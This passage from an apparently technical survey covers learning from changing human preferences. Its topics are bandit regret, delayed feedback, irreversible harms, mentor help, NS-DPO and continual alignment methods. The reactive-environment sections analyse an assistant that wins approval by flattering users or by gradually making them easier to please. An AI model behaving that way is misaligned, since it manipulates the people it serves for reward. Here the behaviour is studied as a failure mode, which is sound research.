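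Discounting old comparisons, as one variant of DPO does, makes sense when preferences have changed. If recent votes are instead unrepresentative, careless or fake, discounting gives them more weight. The pool of raters can easily change on a public site such as Chatbot Arena, where any visitor can vote between two models' answers. Kolpaczki and colleagues mention a smaller case, in which several people share a music account and the user's apparent tastes jump when a different person starts listening.

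*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) provides a test of whether two sets of comparisons have the same underlying probabilities, without assuming any ordering. The test could detect the drop from 70% to 58%, but a developer would need other data to find the cause. Asking the same raters to judge the same pairs again would keep the pool of raters fixed, and questions with known answers would reveal careless raters. Random mistakes also leave a pattern, because they pull the preference rate for every pair towards 50%. They can't reverse a majority unless raters are wrong more than half the time.

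Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, analyse labels that depart from a fixed truth. In each of T episodes, n sources, such as raters or reward models, compare the system's output with that of a fixed reference system. An ideal judge would prefer the system's output with some probability p*, which depends on a reward function that never changes. Source i prefers it with probability pᵢ instead. The deviation budget ω limits how far each source can depart from the ideal judge in total:

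Σₜ |pᵢ,ₜ − p*ₜ| ≤ ω for every source i

For a system that doesn't have to learn how its actions affect later situations, they give an algorithm with regret of order √(T/n) + ω, ignoring logarithms and the number of features. Adding sources reduces the regret from random noise but not from shared bias. With a million episodes and ω = 1,000, going from 4 sources to 100 lowers the total only from 1,500 to 1,100. An ω of 1,000 allows an average deviation of only a tenth of a percentage point per episode. If every source is off by five points throughout, ω is 50,000 and the bound is at least 0.05 per episode.

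No algorithm can avoid the dependence on ω. Suppose one of two actions is better by ω/T, and every source reports a tie. The sources stay within the budget, but the learner cannot tell which action is better, so its expected loss is of order ω. Shi and colleagues show that a learner that ignores the deviations and treats all labels as unbiased can lose much more, on the order of ω√T, or T if that is smaller. Their algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons for which its estimates are still uncertain, because biased labels could mislead it most there.

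The same labels can give very different variation and deviation budgets. Suppose brief answers win 70% of comparisons for the first half of a million rounds and 58% for the second half. If preferences changed, the variation budget V is 0.12, the size of the single change. If the true preference stayed at 70%, every label in the second half deviated by 0.12, so the deviation budget ω is 60,000. A learner should forget the old labels if it treats the change as drift, but distrust the new ones if it treats the change as error. The theorems bound the loss for a chosen target, but the labels can't determine which target is right. Shi and colleagues leave genuine disagreement between people to future work.

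### Whether human preferences are ordered

The strongest tracking results need both ordering conditions, and there is evidence that people violate even weaker ones. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains that we would expect strong transitivity if choices depended only on the options' positions on a single scale. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) notes that researchers have reported intransitive patterns in psychology and e-sports.

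The psychological evidence includes a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky. According to *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), each subject chose between all pairs of five gambles, 20 times per pair. With 20 choices, an observed rate has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so some apparent violations of transitivity could be chance. Gambles also differ from written answers, so these studies don't establish how often preferences over answers are intransitive.

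Groups can have cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent. Suppose a third of users rank three styles brief > detailed > chatty, another third detailed > chatty > brief, and the rest chatty > brief > detailed. Then two-thirds of users prefer brief to detailed, detailed to chatty, and chatty to brief, so no style is a Condorcet winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with at least three labelers, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The proof relies on particular assumptions about how labelers' rankings are randomly generated. A Condorcet winner can still exist if the cycle is among inferior answers, but any cycle rules out the complete ranking that METASWIFT's guarantee requires.

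Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to cyclic preferences doesn't remove the cycle. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that training finds the model closest to the actual comparison probabilities, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. In the cycle above, if developers compare only brief with detailed and detailed with chatty, the fitted scores put brief first. If they compare only detailed with chatty and chatty with brief, the scores put brief last. Updating an assistant changes the answers it generates and therefore which pairs people compare, so its reward model could appear to follow a change in preferences when nobody's preferences have changed.

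The results that transfer to continual alignment therefore depend on how consistently people rank the options. If there is always a Condorcet winner, a learner can follow it from comparisons alone without knowing how often it changes, as long as it doesn't change too often. To ignore harmless changes of winner, the learner needs stronger ordering conditions, which human preferences are not known to meet. Developers can avoid those conditions by following the Borda winner, but the learner then learns more slowly, and which option wins depends on what else is on the list.

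## Reactive environments, delayed feedback and irreversible mistakes

The guarantees described so far mostly assume that people's preferences would have changed in the same way whatever the assistant did. They also assume that feedback arrives promptly and that the assistant can change course without penalty and recover from any mistake. A long deployment is likely to violate all of these assumptions.

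### When users react to the assistant

Suppose an assistant can give candid or flattering answers. Users enjoy flattery, but it makes them trust the next answer less, so approval also depends on what the assistant said before:

| Previous answer | Approval of a candid answer | Approval of a flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 70% | 80% |
| Flattering | 40% | 50% |

A flattering answer is ten percentage points more likely to be approved than a candid one, whatever the previous answer was. But over 1,000 answers, an assistant that always flatters gets about 500 approvals, while one that is always candid gets about 700.

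Static and dynamic regret both rank the flattering assistant above the candid one. Both measures take the previous answers as given, which makes flattery the better choice in every round, so the flattering assistant has no regret and the candid one has a regret of 100. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) argues that regret loses much of its meaning in such cases. Regret compares the learner's reward with what it would have earned by playing a different arm while the environment kept reacting to its original choices, which no learner could do. A learner can even keep its regret low by causing the environment to make every option equally bad.

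They propose policy regret instead. If μₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) is the mean reward in round t when the learner has played a₁ to aₜ, then, averaged over the learner's random choices,

policy regret = maxₐ Σₜ μₜ(a, …, a) − Σₜ μₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

The benchmark now includes how the environment would have reacted if arm a had been played from the start. In the example, the flattering assistant has a policy regret of 200 and the candid one has none. If the environment's changes are oblivious, meaning they don't depend on the assistant's actions, policy regret equals static regret. Policy regret still measures only approval, so an assistant could lower it by making its users easier to please.

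### Permanent reactions

No learner can guarantee low policy regret in every environment. Arora and colleagues prove this with an environment that reacts only to the first move. With K arms, any learner has at least one arm that it plays first with probability p of at least 1/K. If the learner starts with that arm, the reward is 0 in every later round. If it starts with any other arm, the reward is 1 in every round. The expected policy regret over T rounds is about pT, which is at least 500,000 for two arms and a million rounds. Ordinary regret is zero because all arms give the same reward from the second round on.

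Careful exploration can't help, because the learner can discover the rule only by making the fatal move. An individual user can behave like this environment, for instance by leaving for good after one bad answer. A service with many users can learn from those who leave and treat later users differently, as long as each user reacts only to their own experience. If early failures ruin the assistant's reputation with everyone, the service is in the same position as the learner in the proof.

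### Limited memory and mini-batches

Learners can do much better if the environment forgets. Arora and colleagues call an environment m-memory-bounded if each reward depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. In the flattery example, m is 1. Their method takes an ordinary bandit algorithm and slows it down:

1. Divide the T rounds into mini-batches of τ rounds each, with τ larger than m.
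2. Let the algorithm pick an arm, and play that arm for the whole mini-batch.
3. Give the algorithm the average reward of the mini-batch as if it came from a single round.

After the first m rounds of a mini-batch, arms played before it no longer affect the reward, so the mini-batch's average is close to what the current arm would earn if the learner always played it. With mini-batches of 47 answers, a switch from flattery to candour earns 40% approval on the first answer and 70% on the other 46, an average of 69%. A switch from candour to flattery averages 51%. The algorithm can therefore learn that candour is better, even though flattery would earn more approval than candour in any given round.

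If the original algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret of the slower version is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is the original regret over T/τ decisions, each of which now affects τ rounds. The second covers the first m rounds of each mini-batch, and the third covers an incomplete mini-batch at the end. Longer mini-batches raise the first term and lower the second. With a suitable τ, regret of order T^q becomes policy regret of order T^(1/(2−q)), so √T becomes T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, that is an increase from 1,000 to 10,000, ignoring constants.

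Including constants, the bound for Exp3 with two arms, a million rounds and mini-batches of 47 rounds is about 21,000 × (m + 1), or 43,000 for m = 1 and 235,000 for m = 10. A developer who knew that m was 10 could lower the bound to 87,000 by using mini-batches of about 350 rounds.

The guarantee depends on how long the deployment is relative to the memory. Even if the developer knows m, the formula guarantees a loss below 0.1 per answer only when the deployment is about 65,000 times as long as the memory. If people react to the last ten answers, the deployment must last about 650,000 answers. If they react to everything from the past month, it must last more than 5,000 years, regardless of the volume of feedback. A better algorithm might improve the constant, but Dekel, Ding and colleagues proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) that no learner can improve on the T^(2/3) growth rate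 by more than logarithmic factors.

A developer also has to know whether users react only to the answers they have received themselves. If so, the assistant has to keep the same style for each user during a mini-batch, but it can use different styles for different users. If reactions spread through reviews or the news, the whole service has to use one style at a time.

Arora and colleagues extend the result to benchmarks that switch arms at most S times, which is closer to the problem of a moving target. The policy regret is then of order (m + 1)(KS log(KT))^(1/3) T^(2/3). For two arms, a million rounds, ten switches and a memory of one round, their constants give a regret of about 250,000. The theorem treats S as fixed, so it doesn't cover a best style that keeps changing at a steady rate.

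### Policy regret in repeated games

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that, in some settings, any learner with low policy regret has high ordinary regret, and vice versa. The flattery example is one such setting. An assistant can keep ordinary regret low only by flattering nearly all the time, which loses 20 points per answer compared with constant candour. Keeping policy regret low requires it to be candid nearly all the time, which adds a missed gain of ten points per answer to its ordinary regret.

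The conflict disappears in a repeated game between two players who both learn slowly. Arora and colleagues call an algorithm stable if changing the opponent's last m moves would barely change what the algorithm does next. Exp3 is stable because each reward shifts its probabilities only a little. If both players use stable algorithms with low ordinary regret, both also have low policy regret. A slow opponent would have reacted in nearly the same way to a different recent history, so treating its moves as fixed makes little difference. The term added to ordinary regret is of order m√T, or about 10,000 for a million rounds and m = 10.

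Whether this result applies to an assistant depends on how its users react. Users whose expectations shift slightly with each answer may be stable, but those in the flattery example are not, since their approval falls by 30 points after a single answer. Even with stable users, the 2018 definition of policy regret changes only the learner's last m moves, and m must be much smaller than √T, which is 1,000 for a million rounds. If an assistant gradually changes its users over 100,000 answers, hardly any of the effect appears within that window, so the theorem is no reason to worry less about slow, cumulative influence.

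### Feedback that arrives late

A reaction to an answer can also come much later. *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays* (Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin, 2019) considers rewards that arrive d rounds late in an environment that fixes both rewards and delays in advance. A version of Exp3 that updates whenever feedback arrives has static regret of order √((K + d)T), up to a factor of √(ln K), and no learner can improve on that order.

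The reason is that a learner that waits d rounds for each result makes, in effect, only T/d separate decisions. Each decision affects d rounds, and √(T/d) × d is √(dT). The table gives the formula's values for two styles and a million ratings, collected at 100,000 a month and leaving out constants:

| Delay in ratings | Delay in time | Total loss | Loss per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1,400 | 0.0014 |
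| 100 | 43 minutes | 10,100 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 1 month | 316,000 | 0.32 |

Delay does less harm if each arm's rewards always come from the same distribution. According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), it then adds a term to the regret that depends on how many results are outstanding at once, not on the length of the run. With two arms and at most 10,000 results outstanding, the term is about 20,000 whether the run lasts a million rounds or a billion. When rewards can change arbitrarily, delay keeps adding to the regret as the run continues.

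Delay also makes feedback out of date. If ratings arrive d rounds late, all the data are d rounds older. In the earlier calculation of how much data to keep, the error for a window of w ratings and a drift of v per rating then becomes

1/√w + v(w + d)

The best window stays the same, but the learner can't avoid the extra error of vd. With a delay of 10,000 ratings and a drift of 0.000001 per rating, the total error rises from 0.019 to 0.029. At a drift of 0.001, a delay that long makes the feedback useless. *Non-stationary Delayed Online Convex Optimization* (Wan, Yao and Song, 2023) finds a similar interaction for a learner that adjusts continuous quantities and sees the slope of its loss. Its bound on dynamic regret is of order √(d̄T(P + 1)), where d̄ is the average delay and P is the path length of the target. Delay and movement multiply in this bound, so if the target moves at a steady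 rate, a hundredfold increase in delay raises the long-run bound per round tenfold.

When only a few results are very late, Thune and colleagues can reduce the damage by ignoring them. Suppose 1,000 of a million ratings arrive 500,000 rounds late and the rest arrive at once. Waiting for all of them gives a regret bound of about 19,000. Ignoring the late ones gives about 3,400, even if each ignored round counts as a complete loss. This approach is sensible for clicks or thumbs-up ratings. But an assistant's late feedback may come from a patient who discovers months later that reassuring medical advice was wrong, and ignoring it would discard the evidence that matters most.

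The theorem also assumes that the delay does not depend on the arm. Flattering or falsely reassuring answers violate this assumption, since they please people immediately and do their harm later. An assistant that learns from the first thumbs-up receives an immediate but wrong reward for such an answer, rather than a delayed one.

*Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and Colomboni, 2021) studies a setting closer to this situation, in which each action's loss is spread over up to d later rounds and the learner sees only the combined loss from its recent actions. Regret is of order √((d + 1)KT), which is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. With ten styles (K), a million rounds (T) and a d of 10,000, the formula gives 316,000, compared with 100,000 if every late result were labelled with the answer that caused it. Records that connect outcomes to particular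 answers are therefore useful even when they can't make the outcomes arrive sooner. The result doesn't cover consequences that never enter the feedback.

### The cost of changing course

Testing each new version of an assistant takes time and money, and users have to adjust to it. Bandit theorists model this as a fixed penalty each time the learner switches arms. With full information, regret can still grow as √T despite the penalty. Dekel and colleagues proved that, under bandit feedback, a penalty of 1 per switch raises the minimum regret to order K^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

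Their proof uses an environment like the shared moods in the earlier example. The rewards of all arms rise and fall together, and one arm is always better by a small gap ε. A learner that stays with one arm can't tell whether its high rewards come from that arm or from a rise shared by all arms. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) explains intuitively that the learner can find out which arm is better only by switching between them. Identifying a gap of ε takes about 1/ε² switches, and a learner that fails to identify it loses εT. Both quantities equal T^(2/3) when ε is T^(−1/3).

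If the shared fluctuations were independent from round to round, a learner could average them away without switching. If they followed a simple random walk, they would soon leave the range from 0 to 1, unless the steps were too small to hide the gap. Dekel and colleagues use a walk that takes steps on many time scales, so that each switch reveals little and the total stays within range. With the constants in their proof, the minimum loss for two arms and a million rounds is only about six, so the theorem is useful for understanding how the loss grows, not for predicting its size in a particular deployment.

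Gan (2026) found the exact order, K^(1/3) T^(2/3) divided by log^(2/3)(2 + T/K), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*. For two arms and a million rounds, dividing by the logarithmic term lowers the value from 12,600 to about 2,300. The mini-batch method, which plays one arm throughout each block, is therefore not the best way to limit switches. Gan's algorithm switches at random moments within a block and compares average losses just before and just after a switch, over windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds. It gives the most weight to ratings closest to the switch, because the shared mood has had the least time to change. After a bad result, the algorithm may also try another arm briefly.

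This advice conflicts with what a learner should do when users have memories. If m is known, Arora, Dekel and Tewari recommend discarding the first m ratings after a switch, because they still reflect the previous arm. Gan's method gives those ratings the most weight, which is safe in its setting because the environment doesn't react. So a developer who sees approval jump after a release has to know whether users' reactions to the change itself fade quickly.

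Dekel and colleagues also show that if each switch carries a charge of c, the minimum loss is proportional to c^(1/3). A charge a thousand times larger raises that loss only tenfold, because the learner can wait about a hundred times as long between switches. If preferences are drifting, however, waiting longer between updates also leaves the assistant more outdated.

A language model can avoid part of this penalty because it can vary its style from one answer to the next without a new release. The penalty then applies only to changes of model, not to every change of arm. The hard environment also depends on the developer seeing only one arm at a time. If the developer runs two versions simultaneously for randomly chosen users, or asks people to compare the two versions' answers, the shared mood affects both and cancels out. But the developer still has to test both versions before anyone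 uses them.

In *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret*, Qiu, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) connect these problems for learners that adjust continuous quantities. They use the number of missing feedback reports as a penalty on movement, so the learner takes smaller steps when many reports are missing. They handle environments with memory in a similar way. Their bounds hold for moving targets, but the learner has to know the slope of its loss, which it can't get from a thumbs-up alone.

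### Why low regret allows a disaster

A learner can have low regret even if it causes a disaster in its first week. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a catastrophic answer counts for no more than an unhelpful one. A regret bound of 1,000 over a million rounds is excellent by the usual standard, but it allows 1,000 catastrophes.

Ordinary regret also leaves out the effect of a disaster on later rounds. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called Heaven or Hell. One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the learner can't tell beforehand which is which. A learner in Hell has no further regret if the benchmark starts from its current situation, because no action there is any better. The problem has the same structure as Arora, Dekel and Tewari's permanent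 punishment, and policy regret would count every round spent in Hell.

Standard theory avoids the problem by assuming that the learner can always recover, or that something resets the environment periodically. A developer can restore an earlier version of a model, but this resets only the learner. It doesn't undo what users did on the assistant's advice.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore change the objective. The reward in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. If each of a million answers carries a 0.1% risk, the risks sum to 1,000 and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is practically zero. If the risk per answer is one in a million, the chance is 37%. The total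 regret, not just the average, has to approach zero as T grows.

### Asking for help

A learner can't achieve this by trial and error, so Plaut and colleagues let it ask a mentor, such as a doctor supervising a medical AI. When asked, the mentor shows what they would do in the current situation. The goal is for the learner to ask less and less often while its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

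In general, this is impossible. The proof uses a line of situations divided into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk of catastrophe, and advice about one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and the wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000 per round. A learner that asks the mentor 1,000 questions can cover at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. Its chance of getting through all million rounds without a catastrophe is about 1 in 80,000, although the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

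The positive result needs two further assumptions. The mentor's behaviour has to follow a rule from a class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. Advice also has to carry over to similar situations, with a risk that grows at most in proportion to the distance between them. In one of Plaut and colleagues' examples, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries much the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm spot, if the two are otherwise alike. The algorithm then works as follows:

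1. Predict what the mentor would do, based on earlier advice.
2. If the current situation is close to one in which the mentor chose that action, take it.
3. Otherwise, ask the mentor and follow the advice.
4. Occasionally ask in familiar situations too, to keep improving the predictions.

The random questions keep the number of wrong predictions low, and the distance check limits how dangerous each wrong prediction can be. Both the total added risk and the share of rounds with a question approach zero as T grows.

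In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this approach to learners that also have to earn high rewards in an environment where some actions are irreversible. They compare the learner and the mentor each on their own path, so a learner that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of T − 1. For situations described by n numbers, their bounds on both this regret and the number of questions are of order

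T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Ignoring constants, this is about 32,000 questions in a million rounds for n = 1, 530,000 for n = 10 and 930,000 for n = 100. A conversation with a language model is hard to describe in so few numbers, so this guarantee would allow the assistant to ask about nearly every answer. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that when n is large, the bounds barely improve on asking every time, and suggest that starting with a set of existing examples could help. The algorithm also has to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which nobody knows how to do.

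Asking for help lets a developer explore without trying abandoned options on users, because qualified reviewers can assess risky answers that are never sent. This works only for harms that a reviewer can recognise in advance. If the harm becomes apparent only when users reassess the advice years later, the reviewer may approve the same answer the assistant would have given.

Both papers also assume that the mentor's policy never changes. If the mentor's standards drift, old advice becomes outdated even in familiar situations, and the learner has to keep asking. Li and Li (2025), in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, give a rate for a related problem, in which the learner can request a rating in only B of the T rounds. Their algorithm's dynamic regret is near-optimal, at order

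K^(1/3) V^(1/3) T / B^(1/3)

With a steady drift rate v, the loss per round is of order (KvT/B)^(1/3), so it depends on B/T, the share of rounds in which the learner asks for a rating. For two arms and a drift of one in a million, asking every time gives a loss of about 0.013, asking one time in eight gives 0.025, and asking one time in a thousand gives 0.13. As the share shrinks towards zero, the loss keeps growing. The same difficulty arises when the learner asks for advice instead of ratings and the mentor's standards change. An assistant can rely less on help as it gains experience only if the standards it has learned remain valid.

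## Experiments that train language models on changing preferences

Several research groups have trained language models on preferences that change over time, using methods from bandit theory or from work on how neural networks forget. Most simulate the change, so they know the right answer at every moment. Their results show what a training method can do with a given kind of change, but provide little evidence about how people's preferences actually change.

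### Discounting old comparisons

Son and colleagues applied discounting to preference training. They add a date to the Bradley–Terry model, so that an answer's score r(x, y, t) depends on the time t at which someone judges it. The goal is a model that suits preferences at the present time T. Their method, non-stationary DPO or NS-DPO, is ordinary DPO except that each comparison gets a weight that depends on its age:

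Loss(π) = −Σ γ^(T−t−1) log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) )

The sum runs over all comparisons, each with its own date t. With γ = 0.95, a comparison from the latest period has a weight of 1, one from 20 periods earlier 0.36, and one from 50 periods earlier 0.08. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO.

The accompanying theorem covers a simplified model in which a weighted sum of d features determines how likely each answer is. Preferences change when the ideal weights move, and the theorem assumes that the developer knows an upper limit B on the total distance they move over T periods. Every period must also supply some comparisons, and the reference model's answers must vary enough to reveal the effect of every feature. Son and colleagues then set

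γ = 1 − √(B/(dT))

They measure regret at a single moment, as the average score the trained model loses at time T compared with the ideal model for that time. With n comparisons, this regret is at most of order

d B^(1/2) n^(−1/4)

leaving out logarithms. Standard methods that learn from a fixed dataset achieve n^(−1/2) when rewards never change. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many comparisons without drift and 16 times as many with it.

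This rate treats B as fixed while the data accumulate. If preferences keep moving by v per period, B grows in proportion to T, and the short formula gets worse with more data. Substituting B = vT into the theorem's full bound, which is tighter, gives a regret bound that levels off at a constant, of order v^(1/4) if the drift is slow. A bandit learner's average loss levels off similarly under steady drift.

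The budget B is harder to determine than the variation budget V in the bandit theorems, because B is a distance between feature weights, which nobody observes. V depends on approval rates, which a developer can estimate for styles still in use.

### Results with simulated drift

In the smallest experiment, 16 possible answers have eight known features, and each of 100 periods supplies 20 comparisons. The ideal weights stay fixed for 33 periods, rotate over the next 33 and then stay fixed again. They travel a distance of about 3.1, for which the formula gives a γ of about 0.94. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which training has shifted the model towards the answer people now prefer, so guessing would get 50%. It stayed above 80% for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97, so the exact value hardly mattered. A sliding window reached similar accuracy, but it needed more training steps and was more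 sensitive to the choice of window length. Ordinary DPO did worse than both.

The other experiments fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model with seven billion parameters. One used survey questions on global issues and the answers people gave in different countries. For the first 33 of 100 periods, the labels followed American opinion. They then shifted gradually to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion, which supplied the labels for the final third. NS-DPO was more than 60% accurate on current preferences, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Writing the date into each prompt made little difference to ordinary DPO, so the dates alone did not make the model favour recent opinion.

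In a second experiment, one reward model labelled all comparisons before a change point and a different reward model labelled the rest. Son and colleagues varied the date of the change and the share of comparisons on which the two reward models disagreed. The weights show why discounting helps most when the change is recent:

| First period with new labels | Share of new labels in the data | Share of total weight with γ = 0.95 |
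|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

If the reward models always disagree and the change comes in period 81, four-fifths of the labels are the reverse of what the model should learn. Ordinary DPO learns the old preference because most of the data reflects it. Discounting gives older labels less weight, so the new ones outweigh them. Discounting was up to 20 percentage points more accurate when the change was late and most labels flipped. When the reward models disagreed on 70% of comparisons or fewer, the two methods performed about equally.

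NS-DPO also matched ordinary DPO when preferences didn't change. A bandit learner that discounts old data keeps losing reward by re-exploring weak options, but NS-DPO learns from a fixed dataset and doesn't explore, so discounting only makes its estimates less precise. With γ = 0.95, 10,000 comparisons spread evenly over 100 periods give about as much precision as 3,900 equally weighted ones, which was apparently enough here.

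A third experiment switched the labels from a measure of helpfulness to a measure of safety. When the switch was gradual, NS-DPO beat ordinary DPO by more than ten points. But for this dataset Son and colleagues chose γ using the date of the change:

γ = 1 − log(100)/(100 − date of change)

For a change in period 80, this gives γ = 0.77, so every comparison from before the change has a weight below 1%. To choose γ this way, a developer would first have to discover that a change had happened. The other language model experiments used γ = 0.95, so none of them used the theorem's formula.

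The simulations suit discounting in other ways too. Every comparison had a correct date, and preferences moved in one direction and stayed there, so an older label was never a better guide than a newer one. The change was also oblivious, because the model trained once on a finished dataset and nothing it wrote could influence later labels. A shift from American to German opinion is also different from a change in what Americans think. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) comes closer to the real problem by fitting preference models, including a fine-tuned GPT-2, to people's own moral judgments as these changed.

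### Agents that learn from corrections

An assistant can also follow changing preferences without any retraining, by keeping notes on each user. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built an agent that handles each request in three steps:

1. Look up the notes on this user. If the request is ambiguous and no note settles it, ask a question.
2. Act on the request.
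3. If the user objects, use the correction to add a note or rewrite an old one.

In their example, the agent asks Kate what she likes to drink and records Coke as the answer. It later brings her Coke when she is sleepy, and she explains that she prefers tea then. Some time later she switches to coffee, but the agent confidently brings tea, with no reason to ask because its notes already contain an answer.

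Liang and colleagues prove that an agent can't solve this last problem by asking questions only when it is unsure. Suppose there are two actions, and the right one switches once, at a time that is equally likely to be any of T rounds. The requests look the same before and after the switch, so an agent that ignores corrections gets no information about when it happens. In round t, the old action is wrong with probability t/T and the new one with probability 1 − t/T. The agent's best plan is to change actions halfway through, which still leads to about T/4 errors on average, or 250,000 in a million requests. An agent that updates after its first error following each switch makes at most one error per switch.

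This second result is much better than anything possible in a bandit problem. With ten switches, two arms and a million rounds, a bandit learner's worst-case loss is in the thousands. The difference comes from the feedback. Each correction is truthful and reveals the right action, whereas a thumbs-down reveals only that someone disliked the action taken. The proof also assumes that users object whenever the agent's choice is no longer the best. A user who still quite likes tea might drink it and say nothing, and the agent would never learn that they now prefer coffee.

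An agent can also discover a changed preference without being corrected if it occasionally asks whether an old note still holds, just as a bandit learner can discover that an abandoned arm has improved by trying it again. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the agent never asks about preferences it considers settled.

The experiments used simulated users. In the household tasks, a language model played 40 people with detailed preferences, such as herbal tea when drowsy and ice water when dehydrated. In the shopping tasks, 20 simulated customers each had requirements for products, and the agent had to pick one of three items or none. After a round of learning and a test, Liang and colleagues changed every user's preferences, let the agents learn again and gave them a second test. Agents got no feedback during the tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent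 completed correctly:

| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions ended up doing worse than one with no memory. After preferences changed, it rarely asked for clarification, even though it was systematically wrong. But in the shop, the same agent improved from 34.4% to 56.0%, so questions can still help when preferences change. Adding questions to corrections made almost no difference in the household tasks after the change, at 68.8% compared with 68.3% for corrections alone.

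Comparisons between the two tests are less reliable. The agent without memory can't learn, yet its household score rose by 12.5 points, which suggests that the new preferences were easier to guess. The agents make well over the theorem's one error per switch, because each correction reveals only one of a simulated person's many preferences.

### Methods that preserve old preferences

When an agent replaces a note about Kate's drink, its other notes don't change, but training a model changes parameters that affect many behaviours. Learning something new can therefore damage what the model learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes the TRACE benchmark, in which training on a series of new tasks weakened both instruction following and safety. Some of the measured loss is recoverable, because the model still has the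 knowledge but no longer applies it to the task. Freezing the model's bottom layers largely prevents this kind of loss.

Much of the research on continual alignment aims to prevent forgetting. *CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) modifies the reinforcement learning step of RLHF by weighting training samples differently, so that some mainly train the model on the new preferences and others mainly reinforce what it already does.

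*COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) makes preservation an explicit constraint. For each task, it computes the ideal solution to the penalised training problem and stores the relative probabilities that solution gives to a sample of answers. When the model trains on a later task, it must stay close to these stored probabilities. If it moves too far, the penalty for doing so increases automatically until it moves back.

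The COPR experiments trained a Llama model with seven billion parameters on three tasks in turn: answering questions, summarising Reddit posts and continuing film reviews in a positive tone. Automatic judges scored the results from 0 to 1. After all three tasks, COPR averaged 0.778, compared with 0.758 for DPO with 5% of the old data mixed in. Retraining on all the data whenever a task arrived gave 0.786. Without the constraints, COPR's average fell to 0.712.

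*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of these methods. Its stated objective is to satisfy the preferences from every task so far, with equal weight. The first of its two main parts multiplies the DPO loss for each comparison by (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the model's implicit scores give to the recorded choice. A comparison with p = 0.88 keeps about 1% of its loss, while one with p = 0.12 keeps 77%. Training therefore concentrates on comparisons that the model gets wrong, including stored examples from earlier tasks.

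The second part of the method edits the parameter changes after each task. It removes small components as noise, then splits the rest into a piece that lies along directions in which earlier tasks also changed the parameters and a piece that is independent of those directions. It keeps the independent piece in full and halves the overlapping one, on the assumption that overlap means conflict with what the model learned from earlier tasks.

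Li and colleagues tested this on six datasets in turn, covering instructions, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. Another language model judged the answers. Backward transfer is the average change in a model's score on earlier tasks between the time it learned them and the end of training:

| Method | Final score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Training on each task in turn | 39.7 | −9.2 |
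| CPPO | 46.1 | −10.2 |
| Mixing in stored examples | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| Training on all six tasks together | 57.0 | Not applicable |

LifeAlign did about as well as training on all six tasks at once, and its backward transfer was still slightly positive when the task order was reversed. But the tasks cover different subjects and qualities, and none teaches the model that people's preferences on an earlier task have changed, so the experiment doesn't test whether LifeAlign can follow preference drift.

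### Why preserving and discarding conflict

Suppose an assistant learns from its early training data to refuse help with poisoning someone and to prefer brief answers. Its recent data contain no requests about poison, and most users now prefer detailed answers.

| Early lesson | Recent comparisons | Effect of discounting | Effect of preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse help with poisoning | None | The lesson fades | The lesson survives |
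| Prefer brief answers | Mostly favour detailed ones | The model follows the change | The model resists the change |

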